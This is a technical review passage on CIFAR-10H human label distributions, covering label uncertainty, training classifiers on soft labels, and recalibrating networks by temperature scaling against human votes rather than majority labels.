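The 2,571 participants worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After a training phase, each classified 200 photographs, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten class names around the image. The positions of the names varied between participants, so a habit of clicking in one corner would not favour one class. Participants were asked to answer quickly and accurately but had no time limit, and they took 15 minutes on average.

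Every 20 trials, participants labelled an obvious image as an attention check. Peterson and colleagues removed the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these checks right. All 511,400 judgments come from the remaining 2,557 people, who made 200 each. Each photograph received between 47 and 63 judgments.

The original CIFAR-10 labellers only decided whether to keep each search result. In the relabelling, annotators could also vote "dog" or "deer" for a photograph labelled "cat".

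Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because they expected people to disagree about it. People make so few mistakes on sharp photographs of distinct classes that 50 judgments per image would reveal little disagreement. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32×32 pixels, and some lie close to the boundary between two classes. Part of the disagreement comes from the low resolution, and the same animal might be unmistakable in a larger picture. A classifier gets the same pixels as the participants, so the photograph is ambiguous for the classifier too.

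### How often people disagree

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, condensed each photograph's judgments into one score. If $q_k$ is the share of people who chose class $k$, and $c$ is the original label, the score is

$$\text{label uncertainty} = 1 - q_c + \max_{k \neq c} q_k.$$

The score is 0 if everyone chose the original label, 1 if another class was equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other class. A photograph labelled "cat" that 60% of people call a cat and 40% call a dog scores 0.8.

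More than 80% of the test photographs score below 0.1. With 51 judgments, a photograph of a cat scores 0.08 if two people label it a dog and 0.12 if three do, so most photographs have at most a few dissenting votes. About 2% of the test photographs (200) score above 0.7, and at most 65% of people chose the original label for each of these. "Heavily disputed" refers to these 200 photographs in the rest of this section.

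The average score is below 0.1, so on average less than 9% of the votes on a photograph went against its original label. This follows because the most popular of the nine other classes must get at least a ninth of the dissenting votes, which makes the score at least 10/9 of the dissenting share. The figure is below 5% in the likelier case that most disputes involve two classes, because the dissenters on each photograph then mostly agree with one another.

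Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. Peterson and colleagues give the example that dogs are easier to confuse with cats than with cars. The CIFAR-10N labellers also mistook some deer for horses. But a photograph's class is only a rough indicator of how ambiguous it is, because most photographs of cats are easy to recognise. The training experiments on CIFAR-10H tested how much information about individual photographs adds to information about their classes.

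### How badly standard networks match people

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training labels, then computed their loss on the test photographs once with the original labels and once with the human distributions. In the second calculation, if 40% of people chose "dog" for a photograph, the loss term for "dog" had a weight of 40%.

Even a perfect prediction has some loss on the human distributions, because no single set of probabilities can agree with people who disagree with each other. The minimum is the average entropy of the distributions, a measure of how spread out they are. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give this as 0.17 for CIFAR-10H. Subtracting it leaves the part of the loss that comes from the network's mismatch with people, assuming that both studies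 used natural logarithms:

| Network | Loss, original labels | Loss, human distributions | Human loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| PyramidNet | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The models' mismatch with people is two to three times their loss on the original labels. From VGG to PyramidNet, the loss on the original labels falls by more than half, but the mismatch falls by less than a third. Shake-Shake, the state of the art among the eight designs, was not one of the three that matched people best.

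These losses overstate how much ambiguity the networks fail to capture. Suppose 50 of 51 people call a photograph a ship, one calls it a truck, and the network assigns "truck" a probability of one in a million. That one vote adds 13.8/51, or 0.27, to the photograph's loss, which is more than the average minimum of 0.17. A large mismatch can therefore come from stray votes on clear photographs, as well as from real disagreement that the network's probabilities don't reflect.

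### What training on human labels changed

To see whether networks could learn human uncertainty, Peterson and colleagues took the trained networks and trained them further on 9,000 of the test photographs, then scored them on the other 1,000. They repeated this ten times so that every photograph served once for scoring. The table shows the loss on human distributions after further training with different kinds of labels:

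| Labels used for further training | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Original labels with mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Average human distribution of the class | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Human distribution of the photograph | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| One label drawn from that distribution on every pass | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

With class averages, every cat has the same soft label, with a little probability on "dog" and less on "truck". Training on these averages gave 60% to 74% of the improvement from training on each photograph's own distribution. The rest must come from differences between photographs of the same class. The networks were scored on photographs outside their training set, so they had learned something general about which photographs people disagree about.

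But mixup, which uses no human judgments beyond the original labels, gave DenseNet about 85% of the improvement, more than the class averages did, though it gave PyramidNet only 9%. DenseNet's mismatch with people was apparently mostly general overconfidence, which mixup reduced without information about which photographs were ambiguous.

In Nakkiran and Bansal's cat experiment, each cat kept one label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. The networks in the bottom row also trained on each photograph many times, but its label was redrawn each time, so they could not fit any single label. They matched people as well as networks trained on the full distributions did. Label uncertainty therefore need not produce confident predictions, provided that the training labels reflect it instead of being fixed after one draw.

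These gains barely show when networks are scored against single labels. On the original test labels, networks trained on human distributions had slightly higher losses than those trained further on the original labels: 0.21 against 0.20 for VGG, 0.17 against 0.14 for DenseNet, and 0.13 against 0.11 for PyramidNet. This is expected, because scoring against voted labels penalises networks that lower their confidence on disputed images. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, all three networks did better after training on human distributions. VGG's loss, for example, was 0.49, against 0.62 after training on the original labels. Less extreme confidence probably helps there because networks make more errors on the new photographs.

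### Confidence on wrong answers

In another experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained all eight designs from scratch on CIFAR-10H, with either the original labels or the human distributions. Networks trained on the human distributions were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Using the human distributions also raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered the loss from 0.7 to 0.5 on the 50,000 photographs of the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set, which served as the test set here.

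The experiment shows that soft labels make wrong answers less confident, but it doesn't establish that the confident errors were on ambiguous photographs, because softening every prediction would have a similar effect. With two classes and a temperature of 2, for example, a confidence of 0.999 falls to 0.97, while a confidence of 0.90 falls to 0.75. Wrong answers usually start with lower confidence than right ones, so they lose more of it even if the network has learned nothing about which photographs people disagree on. Finding out whether the errors were on ambiguous photographs requires comparing them with the human votes for each photograph.

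### How many errors fall on disputed photographs

Zhang and Evans trained five network designs, from a four-layer network to a WideResNet, and saved a copy of each after every five passes through the training data. For each copy, they computed the average label uncertainty of the photographs it got wrong. This average rose as accuracy improved. Early in training, a network misses many photographs that people find easy. Later it gets most of those right, and a larger share of its remaining errors are on photographs that people label differently.

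Even so, the average label uncertainty of misclassified photographs is low. Zhang and Evans also examined published networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. The photographs these networks misclassified had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, about twice the average for the whole test set or more. For comparison, a photograph on which people split 90 to 10 scores 0.2. At most about a third of the errors can be on heavily disputed photographs, those scoring above 0.7, because a larger share would push the average above 0.23.

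For a robust network with 89.7% accuracy, they removed the 2% of photographs with the highest label uncertainty, and accuracy on the rest was 90.3%. The network made about 1,030 errors on all 10,000 photographs and about 950 on the remaining 9,800, so about 80 of its errors were on the 200 removed photographs. It got about 40% of those wrong, compared with just under 10% of the others, but they were so rare that they accounted for only about 8% of all errors. Rounding in the published accuracies could move that share to 7% or 9%.

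The number of heavily disputed photographs is fixed, while the number of errors depends on the network. Ambiguity can therefore account for a larger share of the errors of a more accurate network:

| Accuracy | Errors in 10,000 | Share on disputed photographs, if the network gets all 200 wrong | Share if it gets 40% of them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 2,200 | 9% | 4% |
| 89.7% | 1,030 | 19% | 8% (measured) |
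| 93.8% | 620 | 32% | 13% |
| 98% | 200 | 100% | 40% |

The top row corresponds to the CIFAR-10 network that Shahnazari and colleagues tested. They blamed its results on high label uncertainty, but heavily disputed photographs can explain at most 9% of its errors. The true share is probably lower, because its 78% accuracy excludes its least confident predictions. Ambiguity could explain much of the remaining error for a network with 98% accuracy, but the table does not show that it does, because such a network may also get most of the disputed photographs right.

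A lower threshold for ambiguity would raise these shares, since up to 18% of the photographs score between 0.1 and 0.7. However, the original label is still the most popular answer for every photograph that scores below 1, so a network that always gave the most popular answer would get all of them right. Mild disagreement therefore does not make errors unavoidable, but it may still be a sign of difficulty, because a dark or badly cropped photograph can mislead a few people and many networks. LeNet was also less accurate on the handwritten digits that Pavlovic and colleagues' annotators disputed.

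The human votes provide a check on the earlier estimate of how many photographs with a 70/30 split would be needed to explain all the errors of Guo and colleagues' ResNet-110. That estimate was 21% of the test set, or 15% if the network's answers followed the human split. Each such photograph has a label uncertainty of 0.6, while the average across the test set is below 0.1. At 21% of the test set, these photographs would contribute 0.13 to the average, which is more than the measured total. At 15%, they would contribute 0.09, which is barely possible, and only if people agreed almost perfectly on all the other photographs.

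### Photographs on which a network contradicts the label

These counts cover errors at every level of confidence, so they may not hold for confident errors alone. A network might make its most confident errors on clear photographs or on disputed ones. The search for wrong labels in test sets provides some evidence, because it starts from photographs for which a network confidently predicts a class other than the label.

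The search uses the method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). The network predicts probabilities for images it has not trained on. For each class, the method averages the probability that the network gives that class on images with that label. If the average for "dog" is 0.9, the method flags a photograph labelled "cat" as possibly mislabelled when the network gives "dog" a probability of at least 0.9. Each class has its own threshold, so if a network is generally overconfident about dogs, an image needs a higher "dog" probability to be flagged.

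Northcutt and colleagues used these estimates to decide how many labels to flag in each test set. They flagged the images on which the recorded label's probability fell furthest below that of another class, and had five workers check each one:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images | 100 | 275 |
| Workers confirmed the label | 85 | 221 |
| Counted as label errors | 15 (0.15% of the test set) | 54 (0.54%) |
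| Majority chose the network's class | 10 | 18 |
| Majority chose neither class | 3 | 4 |
| No majority | 2 | 32 |

On CIFAR-10, the workers confirmed 80% of the labels flagged because the network strongly contradicted them. Most of the 54 they did not confirm had no majority for any answer, so these images are better described as ambiguous than as mislabelled. On MNIST, most of the 15 errors were clear mislabellings.

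The label error rates are lower bounds, since nobody checked the images that the method did not flag. Even so, wrong labels probably do not explain the difference between the datasets. At the network error rates implied by Shahnazari and colleagues' results, the 15 known label errors on MNIST would account for at most 7.5% of the networks' errors, and the 54 on CIFAR-10 for at most 2.5%. CIFAR-10 has more label errors, but networks make so many more mistakes on it that label errors explain a smaller share of them.

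Zhang and Evans repeated the search with a ResNet-50 and compared the flagged CIFAR-10 photographs with the 50 or so human judgments per photograph in CIFAR-10H. More than 30% of the flagged photographs had a label uncertainty of exactly zero, meaning everyone had chosen the recorded label. Fewer than a quarter had an uncertainty above 0.5. Both results held however long they made the list, even when it included only the most suspicious photographs.

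Some flagged photographs may not be confident errors, because the network may rank another class first without high confidence. But the two studies, which used different networks and different groups of people, both found that about three quarters or more of the strongest contradictions were on photographs that people found fairly clear. On this evidence, most confident errors on CIFAR-10 come from failures of the network rather than from doubtful pictures or labels.

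### A similar test on ImageNet

*Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven very different networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to investigate why networks make errors on the same images. On 46.0% of the images, nearly all the networks were right, and on another 11.5%, nearly all were wrong. On the remaining 42.5%, the networks gave a mixture of right and wrong answers.

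A reviewer suggested that label ambiguity might explain the mixed results, where one network gets an image right and another gets it wrong. To test this, Meding and colleagues used the worker judgments that Northcutt and colleagues had collected for ImageNet, and counted an image as ambiguous if at least one of the five workers disagreed with the others. By this measure, 9% of the images with mixed results were ambiguous, compared with 8.8% of the whole validation set, so ambiguity does little to explain the mixed results.

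Ambiguity may still explain why networks get an image wrong in the first place. The whole validation set includes both the images nearly every network got right and those nearly every network got wrong, and an average over both could hide a large difference. Of the 4,424 ambiguous images, 2,479 fell outside the group with mixed results. If all of these were among the 5,750 or so images that nearly every network got wrong, 43% of that group would be ambiguous. The comparison also misses any ambiguous images the algorithm didn't flag, because it counts them as unambiguous.

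Meding and colleagues recognised this last problem and added a check that did not depend on the algorithm. In an earlier laboratory experiment, four people had classified 607 of the mixed-result images, and all four agreed on 513 (85%). This shows that most mixed-result images are clear to people, but there is no matching figure for the other images, so the check does not establish whether mixed-result images are less clear.

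Another of their experiments suggests that ambiguity and difficulty both matter. Eight people answered questions about 300 images, 100 from each group. After removing known label errors and balancing the groups, the researchers compared the answers with the networks' average accuracy. Accuracy was 64% on images with one clear main category and 37% on images with none. It was 61% on images that showed their objects normally and 34% on images that showed them from a very odd angle or in another very unusual way. The lack of a main category makes an image ambiguous, while an odd viewpoint only makes it difficult. In this sample, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower in both cases.

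The ImageNet results do not carry over directly to CIFAR-10. An ImageNet photograph often contains several clearly visible objects from different classes, whereas a CIFAR-10 photograph usually contains one object, and the ambiguity is about which class it belongs to.

### Telling ambiguous images from poorly learned ones

One label per photograph is not enough to distinguish ambiguous photographs from clear ones that a network cannot classify reliably. Suppose a network gives 100 photographs a probability of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". The photographs may all be blurs that half of all people would call a cat, or they may be 50 clear cats and 50 clear dogs that the network cannot tell apart. In both cases, about 50 of the labels will be "cat" and 50 will be "dog", so the network is calibrated.

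A second, independent label for each photograph shows whether uncertainty comes from the images or from the network's lack of knowledge. The two labels disagree on about half of the blurred photographs and on none of the clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues, who explain this with the example of doctors reading X-rays, built a general method on it. They call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

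For two classes, the calculation is short. Let $p$ be the share of all people who would call a given photograph a cat, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of $p$ over all photographs that get the same prediction. Then

$$\underbrace{4\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[4p(1-p)]}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{4\,\text{Var}(p)}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

Two people disagree about a photograph with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the ambiguity term is twice the share of photographs on which their labels differ. The total in the example is 1, so if the labels differ on 50 of the 100 photographs, ambiguity accounts for all of it and the network has nothing left to learn from them. If the labels differ on 20, the ambiguity is 0.4, and the other 0.6 comes from what the network has yet to learn.

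A network calibrated in the ordinary sense predicts the correct average, $\bar{p}$. Ahdritz and colleagues define a stricter standard, higher-order calibration, which requires the model to predict the full distribution of $p$ among the photographs it treats alike. They prove that such a model's estimate of ambiguity is correct on average within each such group. Two labels per image are enough for the measure in the formula, while entropy and other measures need more.

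The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H. They first trained a ResNet on 45,000 photographs with one ordinary label each. They then sorted the CIFAR-10H photographs into 100 groups, one for each combination of the ResNet's ten predicted classes and ten ranges of confidence. They used half of these photographs, with several human labels each, to estimate the spread of human opinion in each group, and the other half to test the estimates. The estimates of ambiguity became more accurate with more labels per photograph, and using more than two helped considerably.

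Ahdritz and colleagues also looked at photographs at the two extremes, where the model's estimated uncertainty came mostly from ignorance or mostly from ambiguity. Photographs in the first group tended to show objects from unusual angles or in close crops, and people recognised them easily. Better training could fix errors of this kind. Most photographs in the second group were of poor quality or hard to identify, and the annotators had disagreed about them. A few, such as one of a cat in a person's arms, looked clear but had still divided the annotators.

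The estimates describe groups, so two photographs with the same predicted class and similar confidence get the same split between ambiguity and ignorance, even if one is blurred and the other is sharp. The method also needs several independent labels for each image used in calibration, and the number of images it needs grows steeply with the number of classes and the number of labels per image. CIFAR-10H meets these requirements for the test photographs, but the 50,000 standard training photographs have only one label each.

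## Recalibrating against human label distributions

Temperature scaling usually fits its temperature to held-out images with one label each. Where many people have labelled every image, as in CIFAR-10H, the temperature can be fitted to all their labels instead. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), Tao, Luo and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that single majority-vote labels give too low a temperature, which leaves the network overconfident about which label a randomly chosen person would give.

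### ECE on drawn labels

Tao and colleagues draw one label at random from each image's human label distribution, compute ECE against the drawn labels with 15 equal-width bins, and average the result over 100 draws. If 60% of people call a photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog, its label is "cat" in about 60 of the draws.

Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that ECE makes no sense when people disagree, because it counts every answer as either right or wrong. They proposed that any measure of calibration should at least give a perfect score to a classifier that predicts the exact human distribution for every item. ECE on voted labels fails this requirement, since their oracle had an ECE of 0.25. They recommended comparing the predicted and human distributions item by item, for example by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and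 human shares. For the photograph above, a network that gives 0.78 to cat, 0.11 to dog and the rest to other classes is at a distance of 0.29 from the human votes.

Tao and colleagues reply that ECE is still useful if the labels are drawn from the annotators. It then measures the overconfidence a user would see if one randomly chosen person decided the right answer for each image. They also report the Brier score and log loss against the full human distributions.

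A classifier that predicts the human label distribution exactly has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on labels drawn from that distribution, apart from chance deviations. But an ECE of zero doesn't guarantee that the predictions match the human distribution on any individual image, because errors on different images can cancel within a bin. The Brier score and the total variation distance don't allow this cancellation.

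When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a language model, its ECE on voted labels fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of items on which the model matched people badly, but also the number on which it matched them almost perfectly.

### Why voted labels give too low a temperature

The effect of the labels on the temperature follows from the derivative of the loss. Let $\pi_k$ be the target share of class $k$ for an image, $z_k$ its raw output and $p_k(T)$ the probability that the network gives it at temperature $T$. Then

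$$\frac{\partial}{\partial T}\Bigl(-\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k(T)\Bigr) = \frac{1}{T^2}\Bigl(\sum_k \pi_k z_k - \sum_k p_k(T)\, z_k\Bigr).$$

Raising the temperature lowers the loss whenever the average raw output weighted by the network's own probabilities is larger than the average weighted by the target probabilities.

The photograph's raw outputs are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes. At a temperature of 1, the average of these outputs, weighted by the network's probabilities, is 3.33. With the voted label "cat" as the target, the weighted average is 4, so lowering the temperature reduces the loss. With a human label distribution of 60% cat and 40% dog, it is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, so raising the temperature reduces the loss instead.

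Tao and colleagues state this as a proposition about a group of ambiguous images in the calibration set. They assume that:

- the voted label is the majority class for every image in the group;
- the true share of people who would choose that class is $q$, which is below 1;
- the network gives that class a probability above $q$ on every image in the group.

Under these assumptions, the temperature fitted to voted labels is lower than the one fitted to human distributions:

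$$T_{\text{voted}} < T_{\text{human}}.$$

They note in their proof that the voted-label loss on these images always falls as the temperature falls, because the network already ranks the majority class first. They argue that the loss against the human distribution is lowest where the network's confidence is about $q$.

That last step is exact only for two classes. For the cat photograph, the temperature that best fits the 60/40 target is about 1.07, which still leaves the network's confidence at 0.74. A higher temperature would bring the confidence closer to 0.60 but would also move probability to classes such as frog and truck. Chidambaram and Ge's theorem on overlapping classes relies on the same limitation.

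The bias has the same direction under weaker conditions than the proposition assumes. The fitted temperature makes the two sums in the derivative equal on average over the calibration set. Replacing voted labels with human distributions lowers the average raw output under the target whenever the dissenting votes go mostly to classes with lower raw outputs than the voted class. The temperature then has to rise, whether or not the network was overconfident on those images and regardless of why people cast the dissenting votes.

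### A simulation with three clusters

The bias can be strong enough that recalibration makes a network worse. Tao and colleagues generated three clusters of points on a plane. Everyone would label the left cluster class 0 and the right cluster class 2. In the middle cluster, 70% of people would say class 1 and 30% class 2, so the voted label is always class 1. They trained a small network on the voted labels, then recalibrated it on held-out points that also had voted labels. They tried temperature scaling, Platt scaling and histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin.

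| | ECE, voted labels | ECE, drawn labels |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three methods improved calibration on voted labels and worsened it on drawn labels, mostly because of the middle cluster. The fitted temperature was 0.62, so scaling raised the network's confidence. If the clusters are equally large, a network that is certain of every voted label would be overconfident by 0.30 on a third of the points, or 0.10 overall. The recalibrated networks were overconfident by close to that amount.

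A temperature below 1 is unusual for image classifiers. It arose in the simulation because the network was underconfident on voted labels, so scaling raised its confidence. Most networks trained on CIFAR-10 are overconfident even on voted labels, and ordinary temperature scaling lowers their confidence, but not enough to match human label distributions.

### Error and disagreement

A second proposition from Tao and colleagues concerns which images suffer most. For a single image, they define the error as the gap between the network's confidence in its answer and the share of people who would give that answer. They measure disagreement by the entropy of the human label distribution, which is zero when everyone agrees. The proposition says that after calibration to voted labels, the expected error never falls as entropy rises. It has two assumptions:

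- The network's confidence is roughly the same at every level of disagreement.
- The share of people who choose the majority class falls as entropy rises.

Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.95 on every image. The error is 0.05 when people choose the same class unanimously, zero when 95% choose the majority class, 0.15 when 80% do, and 0.35 when 60% do. As agreement falls, the error rises only once the share of people choosing the majority class is below the classifier's confidence.

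The assumption about confidence is only approximately true. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their confidence with the entropy of the CIFAR-10H votes. The rank correlations were between −0.24 and −0.35, so confidence falls where people disagree, but weakly. As a result, the error grows more slowly than the proposition suggests. Tao and colleagues write that violating this assumption would make the error grow even faster, but that would be true if confidence rose with disagreement.

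On CIFAR-10H, the average error after ordinary temperature scaling still rose from about 2 percentage points for photographs with almost no disagreement among human labelers to about 18 for those with the most.

### Results on CIFAR-10H

For their main vision experiment, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, reaching 97.3% accuracy. They fitted each recalibration method on 5,000 of the CIFAR-10H photographs and tested it on the other 5,000. The Brier score and log loss in the table compare the network's probabilities with the full distributions of human labels.

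| Labels used to fit the temperature | Temperature | ECE, drawn labels | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no recalibration) | 1 | 4.97% | 0.120 | 0.692 |
| Voted labels | 2.03 | 4.29% | 0.112 | 0.363 |
| Human distributions | 3.18 | 1.51% | 0.110 | 0.293 |
| One annotation per photograph | 3.14 | 1.45% | 0.111 | 0.296 |
| Voted labels with uniform smoothing | 3.08 | 1.57% | 0.109 | 0.293 |

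Ordinary scaling removed about a seventh of the ECE on drawn labels, while scaling against the human distributions removed about 70%. A vision transformer with 98.1% accuracy also had a lower ECE after scaling against the human distributions (0.85%) than after ordinary scaling (4.48%).

Ordinary scaling brings the ResNet-50's average confidence close to its accuracy on voted labels, about 97%. Its accuracy on drawn labels is lower because some people voted against the majority. If ordinary scaling works well, the 4.29% ECE that remains on drawn labels is roughly equal to this drop in accuracy, which puts accuracy on drawn labels at about 93%. The 4.29% therefore mainly measures how often people vote against the model's answers that match the majority label.

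Tao and colleagues report average annotator agreement of about 80% on CIFAR-10H, but this result also shows that the figure is wrong or measures something else. If only 80% of votes went to the majority class, the network would be overconfident by about 17 points after ordinary scaling, not 4.

More flexible methods did not help when fitted to voted labels. Dirichlet calibration multiplies the ten raw outputs by a fitted 10×10 matrix and adds ten constants, so it has 110 adjustable numbers, compared with one for a single temperature. Fitted to voted labels, it left an ECE of 4.46%, slightly worse than a single temperature. A method that chose a separate temperature for each photograph, also fitted to voted labels, left 4.40%. Dirichlet calibration fitted to the human distributions left 1.25%, which shows that the choice of labels was keeping the ECE high, rather than the flexibility of the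 correction.

### Why one annotation per photograph is enough

The result with one annotation per photograph looks surprising, since a single vote shows nothing about disagreement on that photograph. But one temperature serves the whole dataset, so it depends only on averages. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, give the identity behind this. If a label $y$ is drawn from the human distribution $\pi$, then

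$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[-\log p_y\bigr] = -\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k.$$

The left side is the expected loss on one drawn label, and the right side is the loss against the full distribution. The two are equal for each photograph, and over 5,000 photographs the chance variation in the drawn labels mostly averages out. When Tao and colleagues repeated the fit with five different sets of drawn labels, the temperature varied by only about 0.04. With the full distributions, about 250 photographs were enough to bring the ECE below 2%.

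In text classification, recalibrating with one human label per example can also work as well as using several. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied Instagram comments that five people had each rated for the severity of cyberbullying. They recalibrated a classifier with a 12-parameter map and got a Brier score of 0.146 whether they fitted the map to one rating per comment or to all five.

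The single annotation has to come from a randomly chosen person who picked freely among the classes. CIFAR-10's original labels don't qualify, because the labellers only confirmed or rejected a search term. For recalibration, those labels behave more like voted labels.

### Smoothing without annotators

The last row of the table used no information about disagreement at all. Tao and colleagues took the voted labels and moved a little probability from each one to all ten classes equally. To choose how much, they averaged the probability that the uncalibrated network did not give to the voted label $y_i^*$ over the $n$ calibration photographs:

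$$\bar{\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p_{y_i^*}(x_i)\bigr).$$

Each target then gave $1-\bar{\varepsilon}$ to the voted class, plus $\bar{\varepsilon}/10$ to every class. A blurred animal and a clear truck got equally soft labels, and an ambiguous cat image got as much probability on "ship" as on "dog". Even so, the fitted temperature was 3.08, close to the 3.18 fitted to the real human distributions.

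The amount of smoothing matters: in a separate comparison on the ResNet-50, ordinary scaling left an ECE of 3.90%, but a fixed smoothing weight of 0.1 raised it to 7.44%, probably by pushing confidence well below accuracy. The weight $\bar{\varepsilon}$ did much better, but it comes from the network's own uncertainty, which need not match how often people disagree. On the vision transformer, smoothing left an ECE of 2.37%, compared with 0.85% using human distributions. On skin-lesion images with simulated dermatologists' labels, smoothing reduced one network's ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while using the simulated label distributions reduced it to 7.1%.

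### A large change in ECE, a small change in Brier score

Another study of the same photographs seems at first to contradict these results. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted one temperature to ordinary labels and another to human distributions, then compared the two Brier scores against human distributions on test data. Dogah calls the difference the soft-label calibration gap:

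$$\text{gap} = \text{Brier}(T_{\text{hard}}) - \text{Brier}(T_{\text{oracle}}).$$

On CIFAR-10H, the gap was only 0.002 to 0.003 for three ResNets trained from scratch. The ResNet-50, for example, scored 0.139 with the ordinary temperature and 0.136 with the other. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a rising step function to each class's probabilities, gave gaps of the same size.

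The two studies agree once one compares the same measure. In Tao and colleagues' results, the Brier score also barely moved, from 0.112 with voted labels to 0.110 with human distributions. ECE adds up differences in probability, whereas the Brier score adds up their squares, and the square of a small number is tiny. Suppose a network's confidence is too high by $d$ on every photograph, and the missing probability belongs in equal parts to the other nine classes. Correcting this lowers the Brier score by

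$$d^2 + 9\left(\frac{d}{9}\right)^2 = \frac{10}{9}\,d^2.$$

The overconfidence left after ordinary scaling, $d = 0.043$, contributes 0.002 to the Brier score. The same correction can therefore look large in ECE and negligible in Brier score.

Fitting the temperature to the human votes lowered the ResNet-50's Brier score, its squared distance from those votes, by only about 8%, from 0.120 to 0.110. This corrected the model's average level of confidence but did little to improve its match with the votes on individual photographs.

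Dogah found much larger gaps in natural language inference, the task of judging how one sentence relates to another. Across three language models and two sets of sentence pairs with 100 human judgements each, the gap averaged 0.079, about 28 times the average on CIFAR-10H. Several features of the study inflate that contrast:

- The sentence pairs come from ChaosNLI, whose creators selected pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. CIFAR-10H covers the whole test set, including thousands of easy photographs.
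- On one of the two sets, the models were right on only 50% to 53% of pairs. Dogah calls this near chance, although random guessing among three answers would get 33%. On the other set alone, the average gap was 0.049.
- Dogah fitted the ordinary temperature on a separate validation set and the other on half of the test data. In language, the gap therefore probably includes the change from ordinary sentence pairs to disputed ones, as well as the change of labels.

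Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on ChaosNLI itself, which avoids the last problem. For one language model, ECE on drawn labels fell from 10.6% to 3.2% and the Brier score fell from 0.537 to 0.520. The Brier score difference of 0.017 is still about eight times the one on CIFAR-10H, and it matches the squared-error calculation for three classes and an overconfidence of 0.106.

More disagreement doesn't always make human distributions more useful for recalibration. In Bisharat and colleagues' cyberbullying data, all five raters agreed on only 4.1% of comments. A temperature fitted to majority labels cut the Brier score from 0.294 to 0.182. Their 12-parameter map reached 0.164 when fitted to majority labels and 0.144 when fitted to the raters' distributions. But on two other datasets, one of ironic text and one of abusive text, a map fitted to the distributions did no better than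 ordinary temperature scaling.

### Ambiguous photographs or misclicks

Tao and colleagues interpret the votes on CIFAR-10H as evidence that the photographs are ambiguous. But some dissenting votes may be slips, where somebody saw a clear picture of a cat and clicked the wrong button. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Dogah tested this, so the arguments for and against it are inferences from published numbers.

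Participants in Peterson and colleagues' experiment were likely to make careless mistakes, because they earned $1.50 for classifying 200 photographs and could get two of the ten attention checks wrong and still pass.

Suppose that every photograph is perfectly clear, but people click a random wrong label 4% of the time. With about 51 votes per photograph, the majority-vote label is still always right, but a label drawn from the votes is wrong 4% of the time. A network calibrated to majority-vote labels is then overconfident by about 4 percentage points on drawn labels, almost exactly what Tao and colleagues measured. Fitting to the votes would raise the temperature and remove the gap, even with one vote per photograph. Uniform smoothing would also work well, because random misclicks spread probability evenly over the wrong classes. The overall ECE results therefore don't show whether the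 gap comes from ambiguity or misclicks.

The right temperature depends on why some annotators dissented. If their votes reflect real doubt about the pictures, the network should be less confident, and 3.18 is the better temperature. If the votes are slips, the network's high confidence in "cat" was justified, and the higher temperature makes it underconfident about what the photographs show.

Other data rule out a slip rate as high as 4%. Singh and Pakrashi report that the votes were unanimous on 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H photographs. If people slip at a rate $s$ regardless of the picture, the chance that none of 51 people slips is $(1-s)^{51}$, so the share of unanimous photographs can't be much higher than that:

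$$(1-s)^{51} \ge 0.357 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \le 0.02.$$

At a 4% slip rate, at most about 12% of photographs would have unanimous votes. The 2% limit applies to the average slip rate, so it holds even if some participants were much more careless than others, as long as participants were spread evenly over the photographs. Random slips can therefore explain at most about 2 of the 4.3 percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, because the limit is calculated as if slips were the only reason any photograph lacks a unanimous vote.

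The votes also suggest that random slips don't explain all the disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi found that the second most common answers were related classes, such as "dog" for cats and "horse" for deer, and that disagreement was highest for deer and cats. Random clicks on shuffled labels would favour no class. The average entropy of the votes was 0.075, on a scale where 1 means an even split over all ten classes. Random slips at a rate of 2% would produce only about 0.04.

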